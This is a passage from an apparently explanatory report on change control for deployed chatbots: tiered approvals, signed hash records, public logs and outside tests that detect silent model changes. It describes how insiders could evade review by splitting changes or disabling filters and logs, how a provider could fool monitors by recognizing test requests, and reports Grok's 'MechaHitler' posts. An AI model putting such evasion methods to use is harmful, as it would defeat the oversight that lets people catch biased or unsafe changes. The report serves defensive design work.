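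Then the company sends 1 percent of traffic to a new snapshot, and the snapshot works well. It gives one customer's agent, which can already read the customer's private files, permission to send email. It stores the weights at lower precision to save money, which causes more mistakes in long calculations. Finally, someone adds the line praising a candidate.

Six of these changes could do harm if we count the attack block, which would do harm if it stayed in place. The spelling correction and the new snapshot are harmless.

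The effect rule in the table uses 10,000 fixed prompts in 20 categories. It requires approval if at least 1 percent of all answers, or 5 percent in any one category, change between pass and fail. The test results are invented. Under the tiered rule, a second person approved a rollout plan along with the new snapshot, much as the FDA does with devices. The rollout step to 1 percent follows that plan.

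| Change | Weights rule | Component rule | Effect rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | No | Yes | No (0%) | Log only |
| Extremism threshold lowered | No | Yes | Yes (6% of its category) | Approval first |
| Emergency block | No | Yes | No (under 0.1%) | Takes effect now, expires unless confirmed |
| Newspaper removed | No | Yes | No (0.1%) | Approval first |
| 1% of traffic to new snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes (12%) | Log only, under the approved plan |
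| Email tool for one customer | No | Yes | No (0%) | Approval first |
| Lower precision | Yes | Yes | Yes (1.4%) | Approval first |
| Line about a candidate | No | Yes | No (0.01%) | Approval by two other people |
| **Changes that go to a second person** | **2** | **8** | **3** | **6** |
| **Harmful changes that don't** | **5 of 6** | **0 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **0 of 6** |

The weights rule misses nearly all of the six changes. The effect rule catches changes that alter many answers but misses those aimed at a few people or one subject. It also misses the email tool, because the test prompts run without that customer's permissions. The component rule and the tiered rule both catch all six if the approvers read carefully.

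The tiered rule saves only two reviews here because the invented week contains only two routine changes, but the savings grow with volume. If the company makes 100 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read, reviewers spend almost 17 hours a day reading under the component rule. If 85 of those changes are spelling corrections and steps in approved plans, reviewers spend two and a half hours a day under the tiered rule.

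That saving depends on honest sorting, and someone who wants to hide a change will try to get it into the lowest tier, so the person making a change shouldn't choose its tier. Software can assign the tier based on which part the change touches. In doubtful cases it should choose the strictest tier, as in the banking rule. Even the exemption for spelling needs care, because a one-letter change can alter the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". The software could exempt a correction only when the old word isn't in the dictionary and the new one is its obvious replacement, and send all other corrections to a person.

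### Changes that name a person, party or issue

The line about a candidate gets the strictest treatment in the table because nobody can undo its effect on votes already cast. Software can also find such lines easily by searching every edit for the names of candidates, parties, officials and ballot measures, and of the company's owner and rivals.

An edit that matches the list would need two approvers, at least one of whom doesn't report to the author's manager. They would see the answers with the names reversed, and an approver could apply the same test to the ranking bonus. The list should also include news sources and campaign sites, because removing a newspaper can favor a politician without mentioning one.

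The search would catch many innocent edits. Before an election, staff update candidate lists and polling details every day, and a correction about a candidate's record may be urgent. A pre-agreed plan can cover updates from a named election partner if the plan treats every candidate the same way. Corrections would still need the extra approver, so the company would have to keep one available during election season.

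Word lists also miss edits that don't use the listed words. None of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler named a group or a party. Issues are also harder to define than people, because an instruction about vaccines or rents may be ordinary product work one year and a campaign issue the next. The list should therefore be used only to raise the level of review, and an edit without a match should still go to the usual approver.

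### Approver fatigue and urgent fixes

People who approve dozens of trivial changes a day tend to stop reading them, and their signatures then give colleagues false confidence. The EBA found a related problem among bank supervisors, who had less capacity to investigate risks on their own initiative because they spent time on applications from banks. This kind of overload is the best practical reason to sort changes into tiers rather than require approval for every edit. A company can also check whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally submitting a bad change on a test copy and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

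Delay is a more serious objection when the change is a safety fix, such as the block on the attackers' phrase. Like the tightened weapons filter discussed earlier, the block can take effect immediately, as long as it expires if no second person confirms it. Nuclear plants have a looser version of this rule. Under the NRC guide, temporary alterations that support maintenance can skip the full review unless the operator expects them to stay in place for more than 90 days while the reactor is running.

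For a chatbot, 90 days would be far too long. Even with an eight-hour limit, a change could reach about 333,000 messages at the invented service. The limit is also useless if the author can save the same block again each time it expires, so the software should refuse a repeat until someone else confirms the block.

If nobody answers the request overnight, the block expires and the attack may resume. For filters against weapons and hacking, the software should therefore start calling more senior staff well before the deadline. The company could also let one person restore the last configuration that two people approved, but that person must restore all of it. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts followed an update that brought back old instructions inside newer code, and letting one person restore any old line would allow the same mistake.

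Changes that name a politician or party shouldn't have an emergency route, except to restore the approved version. Eight hours is long enough for such a change to matter on the day before an election, and it's hard to think of an attack that one employee could stop only by adding praise for a candidate.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

People may try to stay under a threshold by splitting a large change into smaller ones. The bank in the earlier example could lower its mortgage figure by 10 percent, then by 10 percent again. Each step alone would need only notice, but together they remove €1.52 billion, or 1.52 percent of the total, which needs permission. The 2014 regulation forbids this kind of splitting, and the EBA draft clarifies that modifications of the same nature count as one change. If a bank applies a new way of counting collateral to some types of collateral first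 and to others later, it has to add up the effects. A bank may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but it must give the regulator the plan.

Splitting a change into small steps is especially effective at getting it past a test that looks at one step at a time. In the search example, the campaign blog scored 0.78 and the election office 0.80. Suppose the author raises the bonus for campaign sites by 0.01 a day instead of adding 0.05 at once. The first step changes no answers, and the second produces only a tie. On the third day the blog overtakes the election office, and voters get a different source. An approver who sees only the third edit sees a 0.01 increase to a bonus that has been there for two days.

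Measured drift can build up in the same way. Let $D(a,b)$ be the drift statistic from earlier, measured between versions $a$ and $b$. Ten changes that each alter 0.9 percent of the labels stay under a threshold of 1 percent, but together they can alter up to ten times as much:

$$D(v_0, v_{10}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{10} D(v_{i-1}, v_i) = 9\%$$

The remedy is to compare each new version with $v_0$, the last version that a second person approved, instead of with yesterday's version. A large change then crosses the threshold even if the author splits it into small steps. The radiation rule shows why a fixed limit also matters. If each change could use up a tenth of the remaining gap, with no other limit, ten changes would use up 65 percent of the original gap. The separate guideline of 75 rem prevents this, because in the example that starts at 50 rem, a single change of the largest permitted size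 already reaches it.

Adding changes together can also let a good change hide a bad one. An earlier example paired a new block on a political topic with a looser general threshold, and the overall refusal rate fell. The NRC guide calls for reviewing each change separately unless the changes depend on each other, so that a change that adds safety can't offset one that removes it. An AI company should add up effects in the same direction within each subject, but it shouldn't subtract an improvement in one subject from a loss in another.

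### Approvers who can't judge what they see

A second person's approval does little good if they don't understand the change. Someone who reads that a threshold has moved from 70 to 60 percent can't tell which messages the filter will now block. The company could attach a random sample of the messages that only the new setting would block, with personal details removed, and the approver would easily notice the strike leaflets.

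The NRC guide sets a useful standard for this paperwork. The written evaluation must give reasons, not just a completed checklist, in enough detail that an independent reviewer can follow it without asking the person who prepared it. For a minor change, it can be quite short. For the newspaper, one paragraph giving the real reason would be enough, and an author who made the change to help a candidate would have to put a false reason on file under their own name.

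An approver can't read new weights, or all of the training data after a large retraining, but can at least judge the process. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule, moves toward this approach. A nuclear plant now generally needs approval to use a new method of safety analysis unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve a plant's program for validating its methods, and the plant could then change a method within that program without asking again. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages plants from adopting better tools.

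Approving a process in advance suits honest organizations whose main problem is error. It protects less against an insider who knows the process and designs a change to pass it, as in the experiments where outside tests failed to find narrow loyalties. An AI company could therefore use pre-agreed plans for routine steps such as widening a rollout, but still have a second person examine the training data, rewards and results on sensitive subjects before each new set of weights reaches users.

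## How can anyone check that what runs is what was approved?

A second person approves a particular text, number or file, but the approval does little good if the servers then run something else. That happened with Grok in July 2025, when a code update gave the model retired instructions again. An engineer could also get a harmless prompt approved and then load a different one. To enforce an approval rule, a company has to compare the live system with the approved one.

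### A signed record

Suppose the invented chatbot company keeps a record of each approved version of its service, with an entry for every part. Most entries are hashes, which are short fingerprints that a standard formula computes from files. The widely used formula SHA-256 turns a file of any size into one of $2^{256}$ values. That is a 78-digit number of possibilities, so two files are very unlikely to match by accident. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing "now" to "not" in a long prompt produces a completely different one.

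The author and the approver each sign the record with a private key, a secret number stored on a physical device. Any server can check the signatures with the matching public keys. The server then computes the hashes of the parts it has loaded and compares them with those in the record.

| Part | Entry in the record | What a match can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Hash of the weights, one for each precision | What training put into the weights |
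| System prompt | Hash of the template and of each optional passage | That other code adds nothing to the prompt |
| Safety classifier | Hash of its files, plus each threshold | Which messages it will block |
| Retrieval sources | Hash of the source list and ranking settings | What the pages contain |
| Tools | Permitted tools for each type of account | How a model will use them |
| Routing and aliases | Hash of the rules, including experiment flags | Which rule applied to a given request |

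System prompts are awkward to hash because their text varies. xAI's are templates that include or omit passages depending on whether features such as search are on. A template with ten optional passages can produce up to 1,024 versions. Claude's prompt includes the current date and time.

Hashing the template isn't enough either, because Grok's approved template could have matched its hash while other code brought back the retired lines. The server should therefore also check the finished text. It can remove every passage that appears in the record, along with the date and the user's own settings, and raise an alarm if anything is left.

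The timing of the check also matters. If a separate program compares hashes once an hour, it has a one in three chance of catching a change that lasts 20 minutes. It would find the 2 a.m. line about a candidate within the hour. If the servers load only what has two valid signatures, the line never reaches a voter. An emergency block could be allowed to load with one signature and an expiry time.

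Someone who can switch off the check can run something that was not approved, so the signed record should include the check's own settings, and a separate team should control them. For example, in Anthropic's contractor case, one setting disabled both the filters and the logs. If a signed record had listed the filters as on, the servers could have reported the mismatch without relying on those logs.

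The company can also combine the hashes $h_1$ to $h_n$ into one fingerprint for the whole system, by joining them end to end and hashing the result:

$$H = h(h_1 \,\Vert\, h_2 \,\Vert\, \dots \,\Vert\, h_n)$$

If every logged answer includes $H$, staff who receive a complaint a month later can find out exactly which version wrote it.

### What outsiders can trace

Customers usually get nothing like $H$. For their August 2026 scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall rated nine developers on 29 questions about what they disclose after release. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4 percent), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They also rated seven hosts, which run models for customers, on four other questions. Six hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

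None of the nine developers lets an outsider trace an answer to the version the company evaluated. An API response includes a model name, but the company supplies that name and nobody outside can confirm it. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document doesn't link these names to specific snapshots. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions.

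The model host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester can note the hash and request the same version months later, so hosts can offer fixed versions. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. A hash for one model also wouldn't cover a chatbot's search service, filters or router.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so it's unclear how closely two raters would agree. The 44.4 percent also depends on how many points each question is worth. The finding that no developer allows tracing is better supported, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation and archived pages for counterexamples. The scorecard covers only public disclosure, so a company with excellent internal records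 could still score badly.

Testing the service directly can breach a contract. Six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover such testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test in good faith for research or auditing.

### Detecting a change from outside

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its most likely next words. In the earlier example, "close" had a probability of 66.5 percent, so its log probability was −0.41. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of what else the server is processing, so a single different reading doesn't prove that the model has changed.

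Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. For each word $i$ among the $m$ words returned, they averaged its log probability over a set of earlier readings ($\bar a_i$) and a set of later ones ($\bar b_i$), then calculated the average gap:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

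They used a permutation test to judge whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce. The test pools the readings, splits them at random into two new groups many times, and counts how often the gap between the new groups is at least as large as the real one. With three readings before and three after, there are only 20 ways to split them. Even if the real split gives the largest gap, swapping its two groups gives the same gap, so a result this extreme would occur by chance 2 times in 20. With ten readings on each side there are 184,756 splits, and the same result would occur by chance about once in 92,000 times.

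The tests covered five open models and 290 altered copies. The altered model had a higher $S$ than the unaltered one in about 91.5 percent of comparisons. The method could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

This gets around part of the sampling problem described earlier, because training that slants answers about one governor's race probably also changes the model's numbers for "x". But harmless training changes them too.

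They then monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, though such models made up most of the sample. No one has confirmed the 37, because there was no independent record of what had changed. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

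The count probably leaves out small changes, because the researchers ignored any $S$ below 1 to avoid false alarms. A gap of 1 means that a word's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test.

Even a clear result doesn't show what caused it, because further training, a new system prompt, lower precision and a different kind of chip can all change the same numbers. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial edit to the tokenizer. Other changes don't affect the numbers. For example, neither a ranking bonus for campaign sites nor a flag that applies only to other people's accounts affects a request for one token after "x".

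Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and a provider can stop offering them. A provider could also recognize the test requests and return the earlier log probabilities, though it would risk embarrassment if caught.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test that needs only the words of the answer. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next words are almost tied. By the refusal formula given earlier, a word whose score leads by 0.01 appears 50.2 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but more than 99.99 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.001. At temperatures near zero, a tiny change to the model can therefore turn an even split into the same answer every time. To find these prompts, the researchers sent many short random ones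 three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer.

The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier test that uses only answers. A single check is noisy, since three draws from a model split evenly between two answers all match a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used up to five prompts for each endpoint and counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days. They found 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. The public change log of Together AI, a host, confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method is no longer cheap when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first word.

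Both methods compare a service with its own past. A customer of a reseller can do better by comparing the reseller with the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does this by having a model choose from short lists of options, such as numbers or colors, because different models tend to pick different options. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time for the four models studied most closely. For some models, it also flagged small changes to the settings. The test works only if the developer's API is trustworthy, so it can't help someone who suspects the developer.

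Cryptographic proof that an answer came from particular weights would be stronger evidence. One such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A faster method needs the provider's cooperation.

### Do the published prompts match the live ones?

Statistical tests can show that something changed, but people can read the change itself if the developer publishes the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight developers, xAI and Anthropic, published the system prompts for their main chatbots.

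The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that publishing the prompt protects against rogue employees, because nobody could slip in a biased line "without everyone knowing". This works only if the published prompt matches the one in use, and xAI's staff updated their public copy by hand, so the two could differ. To deal with dishonest companies, the project would rely on ordinary corporate law, backed by whistleblower protection. It also acknowledges that a company could get around public prompts through training, so it wants developers to publish the specification they train toward as well.

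xAI's GitHub repository has been useful at times. In July 2025, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a joke calling it "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) could quote the exact lines that xAI added in response, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The repository's history also showed that xAI later added the words "even when asked".

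But the repository failed in the most serious case. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that its history did not contain the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The line may be missing because it came back through code, but anyone who relied on the repository would still have missed it.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI "regularly releases the full text" of its prompts. But by late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository of those prompts, listed the last update as six months earlier. xAI had released new models in March and May, according to Vercel's sales listing *Grok 4.3*. It might have kept the old prompts for them, but readers of the repository couldn't tell whether it had.

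Changes to Anthropic's published prompts are easier to track because the company includes dated past versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, used these versions to build a public history of every edit. The history shows that Anthropic added a long section against reproducing lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. Anthropic also dropped rules against encouraging users to keep talking.

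Those texts are also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, got Claude to list 23 tools whose descriptions are not in the published prompt. In September, the newer Fable 5.1 described rules for ending abusive conversations. These rules were also missing from its published prompt, and the model attributed them to a separate block that the system adds. A model's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but outsiders have few other ways to check. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, so users couldn't look up the word limit that lowered the product's test score.

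Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* notes that a good version history could help regulators learn who changed instructions, when and why. A copy that staff update by hand can't reliably show when a change was made. The fix is for the system that puts a prompt live to publish it at the same moment.

### Public logs of production software

A company could also publish its signed records in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Each new entry contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who kept a copy could tell if the company altered or deleted an old entry.

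Apple runs a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. When it announced the system in 2024, Apple promised to log fingerprints of all the code these servers run and to release the software for researchers to inspect. The server's hardware certifies which software it has loaded, and the phone sends a request only if that software is in the log. Apple designed this to protect privacy, not to show whether answers are slanted.

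An AI company that copied the design could record its weights, filters, prompts and routing rules in a public log, and users' apps could refuse to connect to any server that didn't match it. An engineer who added the line about a candidate at 2 a.m. on the Saturday before the election would then have to leave a public entry. A hash alone would show only that the prompt had changed, so the company would need to publish the text as well.

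For a weapons filter, the company could publish the hash and show the rules privately to an outside examiner, who could recompute the hash and confirm that the rules match. If a threshold is a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone can find it by hashing all 101 possibilities, so the company should add a secret random string before hashing.

A log like this would not cover the contents of web pages or a partner's database. It would include the ranking bonus only if the company also logged its search settings. At 100 changes a day, it would gain 36,500 entries a year, and few people would read them without software that searches for names and parties.

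Browser users would also get weaker protection than iPhone users, because the AI company would supply the web page that does the checking. iPhone users have a milder version of this problem, since Apple also writes the phone's software.

A log would not stop an owner's order, but if the company had to publish the text immediately, reporters could read it before the polls opened.
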